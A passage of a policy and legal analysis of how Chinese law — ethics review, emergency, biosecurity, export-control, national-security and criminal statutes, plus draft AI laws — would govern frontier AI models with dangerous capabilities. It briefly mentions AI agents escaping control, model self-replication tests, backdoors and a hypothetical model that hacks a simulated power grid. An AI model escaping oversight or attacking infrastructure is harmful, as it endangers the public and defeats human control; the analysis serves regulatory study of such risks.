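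When applying, a developer must assess the risks of the technology's *expected* application. A company building a model to repair software could describe the risks of bad repairs and leave out cyberattacks. But Article 17 requires the project leader to identify changes in risk during the project and report them promptly to the committee, which can suspend or end the project. If the model unexpectedly became very good at hacking halfway through training, the project leader should report this. Few other Chinese provisions impose any duty at that point.

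Translation affects how strict the procedure looks. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an unofficial translation, gives one of the committee's possible decisions as "approval after modification". The Chinese text of the measures provides for another review after modification, so the developer cannot proceed just by making the changes. Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms, but the Chinese text contains no such requirement.

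The AI measures have their own list of projects that need a second review, based on the last three items of the 2023 list.

| Category | Would a frontier model fall within it? |
|---|---|
| Systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health | Usually not; the category better suits devices such as brain implants |
| Models and applications that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness | Probably, if it is a general language model; probably not, if it is a specialised coding model |
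| Highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to *anquan* or personal health | Possibly, if the developer builds it into an agent for a hospital or power grid |

The list does not mention hacking, weapons or escape from human control. A general model would most likely need a second review because it could influence public opinion, which also triggers an assessment under the Interim Measures. Unlike the Interim Measures, the ethics list covers the *development* of such models, so a developer cannot avoid the review by keeping the model in-house.

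An in-house model might need a second review by outside experts when a public chatbot would not. Article 26 of the AI measures exempts projects from this review if they go through registration, filing or approval under other AI rules that already include ethical requirements. A company that never launches a service has no such filing to rely on.

Article 32 refers to four laws for penalties: the Science Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The ethics duty in Article 28 of the Data Security Law carries no fine. If a developer skips the ethics review but protects its network and data properly, the agencies will struggle to find a fine for this in any of the four laws.

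### How good a check is ethics review?

The main advantage of ethics review is its timing. A committee can review a project before training begins and again during the work, and can stop it before anyone outside the company has access. The procedure also makes a named person responsible for reporting new risks.

But the developer appoints, pays and houses the committee. The 2023 measures help by requiring the developer to let the committee work independently and to include some members from outside. Still, a committee that halted a large training run would impose an enormous cost on the developer that appointed it. An applicant who objects to a decision appeals to the same committee, and the developer is primarily responsible for investigating its own violations.

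In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui, who had evaded ethics review in China, announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Official investigators found that he had forged the ethics approval. After the babies were born, a court sentenced him under criminal law to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The legislature later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, but it has not created an equivalent for training a dangerous model.

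The outside experts are more independent, but they mainly check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. They can question the committee and the researchers, and can reject the project. The measures do not require them to test the model, and a panel that only reads documents is likely to miss a capability that the developer has not looked for.

Committees also lack an official standard for deciding what is too dangerous. The 2023 measures define an ethical risk as one identified "from an ethical perspective", which is circular. A voluntary framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI is more useful. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable levels of risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, according to Zhang and colleagues. Committees could adopt these thresholds but are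 not obliged to.

In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot of AI ethics review in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks that prompted the pilot. A committee trained to look for these risks may have no member who can judge a test of an AI model's hacking skills.

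The most useful reform would be to expand the list of projects for second review to include models that can carry out cyberattacks or help develop weapons. This would be fairly simple, because the industry and science ministries can adjust the list whenever they need to, and Articles 103 and 107 of the Science Law would give them solid grounds for the change. It would bring outside experts into frontier development without a new statute, though the penalties would remain weak until the State Council or the legislature strengthened them.

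### Emergency law

The Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. It divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The law does not mention AI, but an AI disaster could fall within it as an accident or a threat to public order.

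The legislature has had recent chances to add it. When the State Council presented a full revision in December 2021, it listed six weaknesses in the old law, such as poor information reporting and insufficient emergency supplies, but did not include dangers from new technology. The NPCSC adopted that revision in 2024 and amended the law again on 6 November 2026, as part of a decision on fifteen laws. The 2026 amendment changed only one phrase in Article 29, so that departments of provincial governments and above, rather than county governments and above, must plan the development of emergency systems. AI was on the agenda at the same meeting, where the NPCSC ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports.

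The law does not mention AI, but its general duties on companies might still apply to frontier developers. Every organisation must have a safety management system, regularly identify and assess sources of danger, and remove hidden dangers promptly. It must also report possible emergencies to the local authorities as the rules require. A regulator could reasonably call a model that can disable a power grid a source of danger. The developer would reply that the law's drafters had chemical tanks and crowded buildings in mind, and that no rule specifies when or how to report a model.

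These duties apply before harm occurs, but the main penalties apply only after a "relatively large" emergency. The authorities can then suspend and fine a company that neglected precautions or left a known danger in place.

The national emergency plan mainly organises the work of government and creates no penalties for developers. It does mention AI, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, and they may be right.

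TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has also published emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in models. They recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. An in-house developer could ignore the guidelines, because they are not binding either and are written for service providers.

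### Pathogens and exports

The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Organisations must obtain approval or make a filing for biotechnology research that the authorities class as high-risk or medium-risk, assess the risks and prepare for emergencies. The law defines biotechnology research as work to understand, modify, synthesise or use organisms. This arguably includes training a model to predict which mutations make a virus more contagious, even if the company has no laboratory. Training a general chatbot does not qualify, even if the chatbot learns a good deal of virology, because the company is not trying to understand an organism.

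The penalties are much heavier than those for breaching the ethics measures. Anyone who carries out prohibited biotechnology research faces confiscation of gains, materials and equipment, and a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if the illegal gains are large. Article 61 also bans helping others to develop biological weapons in any way. The ban would plainly apply to a developer that knew a customer was using its model for this purpose and kept the account open. It is doubtful whether it covers a developer that knew only that someone might misuse the model.

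The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technology and data as well as goods. Its most useful provision for AI is Article 12, which requires exporters to apply for a licence even for an item that is not on a control list if they know, or should know, that it may endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. Because the duty extends to what an exporter "should know", a developer cannot escape it by ignoring obvious warning signs.

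The Chengdu company that published a model for predicting viral contagiousness might therefore have needed an export licence, since foreigners could download the weights. The law covers any transfer of controlled items from China to other countries, so the argument that publishing a file does not count as providing it to someone would probably fail here too.

Export control also applies before harm occurs, but only when technology goes to a foreign recipient. It can apply to a model that stays on servers in China if foreigners have access to it, because the law also covers supplying controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals. A developer with a foreign researcher on its staff might need a licence before giving that person a copy of the weights. If all of a developer's staff are Chinese and work in China, export control does not restrict how the developer uses the model.

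### National security review

Article 59 of the National Security Law, passed in 2015, directs the state to review foreign investment, key technologies, network products and "other major matters and activities" that affect or may affect national security. A frontier model could qualify as a key technology, and a large training run as a major activity. The review can take place before any harm occurs.

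Like the Data Security Law's review, this review is a power of the state, and developers have no duty to apply for it. Under Article 60, ministries carry out reviews according to other laws and administrative regulations, so a ministry that wanted to examine an AI project would need a procedure from one of those. The closest one is in the Network Data Security Management Regulations.

The National Security Law also requires organisations to report clues about activities that endanger national security, and to cooperate with security measures. The duty to cooperate gives the authorities wide influence once they know about a dangerous model. The duty to report is less likely to alert them to one, because a dangerous capability is not an activity. However, a developer that discovered a foreign group trying to steal the model's weights would have to report the attempt, and the authorities would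 presumably ask why the group wanted them. The law sets no specific penalties for breaching these duties.

### Computer crimes

The Criminal Law mostly acts after someone has done something harmful, though supplying a tool can be an offence in itself.

| Article | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 285(1) | Intruding into systems for state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology | 3 years |
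| 285(2) | Illegally taking data from other systems or controlling them | 7 years |
| 285(3) | Supplying programs or tools for intrusion or illegal control | 7 years |
| 286 | Damaging computer systems or data with serious consequences | 15 years |
| 286-1 | As a network service provider, refusing to carry out legal security duties after an order to correct, with serious results | 3 years |
| 287-2 | Knowingly giving technical support to online crime | 3 years |

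Article 285(3) could apply to a dangerous model more easily than the similar ban in the Cybersecurity Law. It covers tools "specifically used" for intrusion. A 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution office defines these partly by function, including programs that can get past security measures and take data without authorisation. Read literally, this includes a frontier model that can hack. But the interpretation's list ends with "other" programs specially designed for intrusion, which suggests that the programs listed earlier must also be designed for that purpose, and a general model is not.

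The offence requires the developer to supply the tool to someone, so it does not cover a model kept in-house. Article 286-1 is also a poor fit because it applies to network service providers. All of these crimes require intent, so even a very careless developer would probably not be guilty if its agent escaped by accident.

### An unreleased model that can attack networks

Suppose a privately funded company in Nanjing trains a general language model to speed up its own research. In an isolated test network, the model breaks into a simulated power company and shuts down its control system without human help. The company does not plan to release the model, but its engineers already use it every day. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly run similar tests, evaluating its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing the results.

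None of these laws clearly required the company to run the test. The ethics measures required it to describe its testing methods and assess the risks of the expected application, which was ordinary research. The Emergency Response Law's duty to look for sources of danger is broader, but no rule applies it to AI models. A rival that trained an equally capable model and never tested its hacking ability would probably have broken no law, and it would have known of fewer risks that it was legally required to act on.

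Once the Nanjing company has the result, the project leader must report the change in risk to the ethics committee. Whether the authorities also hear about it depends on whether the list for second review covers the project. A general language model can probably influence public opinion, so the company should already have submitted its development to outside experts and registered the project on a national platform. A major change in risk requires a new review and a new application to the experts, whom the provincial authorities appoint. The government would therefore learn about the hacking capability, but only because the model can also influence public opinion. If the company had trained a specialised coding model instead, it could lawfully report the result to the committee alone.

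No other duty to report fits well. The duty to report cybersecurity incidents depends on actual damage, and there was none because the power company was simulated. A cautious company might still inform the authorities under the Emergency Response Law, since the model could cause a serious accident if it escaped, but the authorities would find it hard to punish a company that did not.

The company's clearest obligation, which comes mainly from the network and data laws, is to secure the model. If it left the weights poorly protected after seeing the test result, it would be much easier to argue that its research endangered national security under Article 107 of the Science Law. The ethics committee could also require better containment as a condition of continuing the research. Neither the Science Law nor the measures specify how well the company must guard the model.

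The hardest question in this case is whether the company must stop. The committee may suspend the project but does not have to. It could reasonably decide that a well-contained model brings more benefit than risk, especially if the company also uses it to find and fix flaws in its own software. If the committee suspended the project and the engineers continued, they would be working without approval, and the authorities could order a correction and issue a warning.

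If the authorities knew about the model, they could also declare the project a danger to national security under Article 107 or start a national security review. Under the Science Law they could order the company to correct its conduct, but it is unclear whether they could terminate the project, because it has no public funding and has made no illegal gains. The review offers a firmer basis for stopping the project, because it allows the authorities to consider the effect on national security directly.

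Criminal law would not apply while the model attacked only the company's own test network, because a company does not illegally intrude into its own systems. It would apply if the engineers had the model attack a real power company's systems without permission, even if only to test whether the result held outside the simulation.

The answer would also change if a government research grant had paid for part of the training. If the authorities found that the project violated Article 107, Article 112 would require them to end it and recover the money. The grant would not make the model any more dangerous, and the company could in principle train it again with private money.

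## Proposals for a dedicated AI law

A dedicated AI law could require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report the results to the authorities and keep the models contained. The Chinese government has planned such a law since 2023, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published an official draft.

### What a new law could add

Existing Chinese laws bind a company because it runs a network, processes data, conducts research or serves the public, and none defines a frontier developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate its computing needs before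 training starts. It is also crude because better methods produce the same abilities with less computing power. A Chinese law would therefore probably have to let the State Council or an agency adjust the number.

Duties under a new law could also start before a service is launched or a product is supplied. They could apply from the start of a large training run, or from the first day that employees use the model in their work.

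A dedicated AI law could also name an agency to enforce it. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police and market regulators now each enforce part of existing law, and there may be no agency responsible for a dangerous model that falls outside all of their fields.

The fourth gap is in sanctions. The highest fine in the Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, which a large developer could treat as a business expense. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, so the legislature has already accepted fines based on turnover.

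The State Council could do much of this by administrative regulation, without the legislature. For example, it could set a new fine for failing to test a model for biological risks. But only a new or amended law could create crimes or raise the existing fines for failing to protect a model's weights properly.

The State Council has not scheduled a regulation specifically about AI for 2026. National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates its list of 24 administrative regulations to write or revise that year, and the closest to AI is the revision of the Internet Information Services Measures. The plan also mentions a regulation on ranked network protection that is still in preparation. It could matter for frontier developers because it might set how well a company must protect the servers that hold a powerful model.

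### Where the legislation stands

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI Law for submission to the NPCSC, according to Caixin Global. The State Council submitted no bill in either year. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

Officials have since made promises that sound alike in English but commit them to different things. In its annual work report, presented on 9 March 2026, the NPCSC said it would "advance" laws on finance and state-owned assets and make a law against cross-border corruption, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation*. On AI, it said it would "strengthen research".

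The State Council and the NPCSC both published their legislative plans for the year on 11 May. The preface to the State Council's plan called for faster progress on comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. The plan then listed 14 bills to submit to the NPCSC that year, each with the department responsible for drafting it, and 28 more in preparation, but neither list included an AI bill. The NPCSC went slightly further in its plan than in its March report. It told the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, with review to follow "as circumstances allow".

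| Stage | What it commits the authorities to | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying whether and how to legislate; there may be no text | AI, in the NPCSC's March report |
| Preparation | Drafting a text, with no promised date for review | AI, in the NPCSC's May plan |
| Scheduled bill | Submitting a named bill during the year | Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, drafted by the police ministry |
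| Deliberation | Reading the bill, usually three times, before a vote | Law against cross-border corruption |

The NPCSC can pass a bill within three months of its first reading. It gave the cross-border corruption bill a first reading in late August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and passed it on 6 November. An AI law could move just as quickly if the ministries agreed on a text. The experience of 2023 and 2024 suggests that reaching agreement is the slow part, and that even a scheduled bill may not appear.

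Since May, officials have talked about the law more often. Global Times (2026) reported that Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, had named comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, published by 信報, reported that on 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, promised to speed up legislation for an AI law. IT之家 reported that he also called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response at the same briefing, but he did not say whether the law would contain them.

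The State Council's executive meeting on 16 October discussed AI and called for better risk assessment, but it did not send an AI bill to the NPCSC. The two bills it sent that day concerned teachers and prices, according to 联合早报.

The most detailed statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. He promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation that would provide the main structure of a wider body of AI law, Caixin reported. The government would also improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

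Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the same briefing, adds that companies would get transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes for supervised trials. Wang also said that developers and operators should manage risks better and be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A legal duty to do this would be close to what California requires of frontier developers. But Wang was describing the government's intentions, and a standard that covers "the whole life" of a system could still be recommended rather than mandatory.

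It may matter that so many of the statements about an AI law come from the NDRC, whose main job is economic planning. The phrase "healthy development" also appears in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, an article that places no duties on companies. A comprehensive AI law could easily consist largely of similar clauses about computing power, data and industrial policy. But the NDRC has taken part in binding rules before, as one of the bodies that issued the Interim Measures.

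Three days after Wang spoke, the NPCSC ended its November session without adopting an AI law. Xinhua's list of the new laws includes laws on Antarctica and public-interest litigation by prosecutors. If the authorities keep to the same calendar, the plans showing whether an AI bill is scheduled for 2027 will come out around May.

### Drafts by scholars

Chinese legal scholars have drafted AI legislation without waiting for the government. In August 2023, soon after the State Council first announced that it would work on an AI law, researchers led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, issued the first version of their Model AI Law, which they have since revised. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) collected reactions from foreign and Chinese specialists that same month.

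The Model Law centers on a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a permit from a national AI authority to develop or provide anything on the list, while anything else would need only a filing. This would address two of the problems with existing law by naming an enforcer and involving it during development. Developers who need a permit would also have to satisfy the authority before they could lawfully proceed, whereas an agency enforcing the Cybersecurity Law can punish a developer only after finding a breach.

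Whether a frontier model needs a permit would then depend on how officials write the list. If they listed systems by use, such as medical diagnosis or recruitment, a general-purpose model might stay off the list until somebody built it into a listed product. If they listed models by what they can do, they would have to decide how a company can tell, before training a model, whether it will need a permit. A threshold based on computing power would avoid that problem, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some small, dangerous ones.

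A group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published the second draft in March 2024. The draft proposes special duties for "critical AI", which includes foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) above a certain level of computing power, parameter count or scale of use. It also includes AI used in critical infrastructure and AI with a major effect on people's rights.

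Zhang's category comes closer than the Model Law's list to a legal definition of a frontier developer, because it applies to foundation models themselves. A model could qualify through its computing power alone, before it had any users. The drafters left the exact thresholds open, which is sensible in a field that changes this fast. However, the duty would have no practical effect until an agency set the thresholds, and developers would lobby over them.

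Neither draft is an official bill, and the NPCSC has no obligation to use them. They are useful mainly as evidence that Chinese lawyers can write a safety duty for frontier AI in ordinary statutory language, so the legislature would not have to copy one from a foreign law.

In October 2026 four research bodies, three of them at Zhejiang University, issued a third proposal, the "Zhejiang University version 1.0". Scholars told Caixin that it protects users' rights through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms.

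Reducing the procedures required before launch could work against frontier safety, because a duty to test a model before release would be one such procedure. But it could also help. A provider of a public chatbot may now face an ethics review, an algorithm filing and a security assessment, all of which focus mainly on content and fairness. A new law could replace these with a single assessment that adds tests for hacking and biological knowledge, and still leave most companies with less paperwork.

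### The draft cybercrime law

A bill on preventing and controlling cybercrime could also impose duties on AI companies. The National Law Review translation lists it among the 28 bills in preparation, which are two stages (as defined above) short of a vote. It was not among the laws the NPCSC passed in November.

The bill's subject limits what it can reasonably require of AI companies. A law on cybercrime can reasonably require a company to watch for customers who use its model to write malware, and perhaps to build in safeguards. It is a less natural place for rules on an AI agent that escapes by accident, since there may be no criminal, or for rules on how a developer tests a model that only its own engineers use.

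A revision of the Product Quality Law is on the same preparatory list and may be more useful. A short amendment extending "products" to software and online services would make agents that run on a developer's servers subject to the law's penalties for breaching safety standards.

### Targeted rules or a general law?

Chinese lawyers have disagreed for several years over whether to make small changes like this one or pass a general AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS's Institute of Law, argued in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily that China should first make rules for particular fields and pass a unified law once conditions are ripe.

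Zhi's main reason is that a rule for one field can deal with that field's actual problems, whereas AI is used in so many ways that a law covering all of them would tend toward vague principles. He adds that China has plenty of experience with short, quickly made rules, and that the drafters of a later law will learn what works from court cases and local legislation. He thinks they first need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules perform.

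Small amendments do not avoid the danger of vagueness. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law was a small, targeted amendment, and it is as vague as any provision in Chinese technology law. It imposes no duties on companies, which is hard to reconcile with Zhi's statement to the newspaper that it already provides a "solid legal basis" for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI.

Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life is "unrealistic and potentially stifling". This is a good argument against putting test scores and computing thresholds into a statute. It is a weaker argument against a statute that creates the duty and leaves the numbers to the State Council or to standards, as the Cybersecurity Law does for critical infrastructure.

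Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, told the same outlet that existing measures leave room for trial and error while controlling risks "dynamically". The article gives examples of these risks. The authorities had punished accounts that used AI to imitate public figures, and police had detained a man for spreading AI-generated lies about two officials. A court had sentenced two people to prison for developing an AI app that produced obscene material, and they had appealed. A supporter of a general law could accept that the present system handles such cases well but point out that they all concern content.

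Trade policy provides better evidence for the targeted approach. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. According to 联合早报, a ministry spokesman said the technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could threaten humanity's common security if malicious groups obtained them. The ministry took comments until 15 November but required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately.

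This rule addresses capability risk, and part of it took effect the day it was published, without a new statute. No general AI law could have taken effect that quickly. But like other export controls, it does not restrict how a Chinese company uses a model at home. The proposal also excludes technologies that have already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This makes sense for export control, since foreigners already have them, but it leaves the rule with no effect on models that anyone can download. It is less clear whether a developer would have to register before publishing the weights of a new model.

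The revised Road Traffic Safety Law, which was before the NPCSC in August, has a similar strength and limit. Its draft contains a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, which fits well in a traffic law because cars already have manufacturers, owners, licences and police who deal with them. A general-purpose model that its developer uses only in-house doesn't belong to any such field. If China keeps regulating AI one field at a time, it may regulate that kind of model last.

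Several lawyers want a broader framework, though for other reasons. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that legislation should focus on overall structure. That structure would guide or require everyone in the industry to attend to important values and interests, and would settle who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Zhou Hui, who leads the Model Law project, calls a sound legal framework a "safety valve" without which AI's potential could become a risk.

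*Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that Nick Chan, a Hong Kong lawyer and deputy to the National People's Congress, hopes legislation will make court decisions more consistent. He also warned against restricting AI too much, and cited cases in which courts took the same view. So support for an AI law in China does not necessarily mean support for strict duties on developers.

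Relying on statutes written for other purposes may leave no one legally responsible for a dangerous capability. This gap matters most for frontier AI, but none of the three remarks is based on it. Dai's second point comes closest, because someone has to decide whether a model that can attack power grids may stay in use, and existing law doesn't assign that decision to anyone. An opponent of a dedicated law could reply that the authorities would act anyway, since they can start a national security review or call the company in. That is probably true once they know about the model, but a company with no duty to test or report has little reason to tell them.

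The courts have begun to fill some gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. They apply existing laws on the express premise that China has no dedicated AI legislation, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026). The court tells judges to distinguish general from specialised models and open from closed ones, because they differ in how far their risks spread and how well anyone can control them. By default, liability requires fault. In judging fault, a court should consider how autonomous the system was, how much harm it could do, and what its developer did, or could technically have done, to prevent that harm.

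If a powerful agent wrecked a hospital's records and its developer had never tested it, the hospital could argue under this guidance that competent developers test such agents and that this one was at fault for not doing so. Over time, rulings for plaintiffs in such cases might create something like a duty to test without new legislation. But a court can act only when someone sues, and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Strict product liability would seldom help either, because the guidance ties it to AI products in physical form. The guidance also allows courts to excuse developers who give away open-source code and disclose its functions and security risks. Above all, courts can award damages only after harm has occurred, not for a near miss.

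Zhi also expects cities and provinces to experiment first. The state magazine Liaowang describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward a more forward-looking national system of safety regulation. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, published draft regulations in the summer of 2026 with what the local newspaper 每日商报 calls the country's first separate chapter on open-source AI. The draft proposes a graded security assessment for open-source technology, a subject that national rules have mostly left alone. But it is still a law to promote the AI industry, and it also offers support for one-person companies and protection from liability over open-source data. A city competing for AI companies has an obvious reason to keep its safety duties light, so the national legislature will probably learn more about subsidies than about dangerous capabilities from local experiments.

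Many of these arguments reflect concern about economic growth. Zhi wants the law to put innovation first, and the NDRC's references to sandboxes and transition periods suggest a similar priority. However, the economic burden of a frontier duty depends heavily on which companies it covers. A rule for every company that uses AI would burden thousands of small firms, while a rule for developers above a high computing threshold might cover one or two dozen companies, most of which already employ people to test their models.

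Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years narrow the disagreement. He wants the legislature to clarify the separate responsibilities of developers, providers and users, and to move the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank at a suitable time, to give them more authority. A general AI law could do this, but so could amending a few articles of the Cybersecurity Law, if the new articles specified what developers must do.
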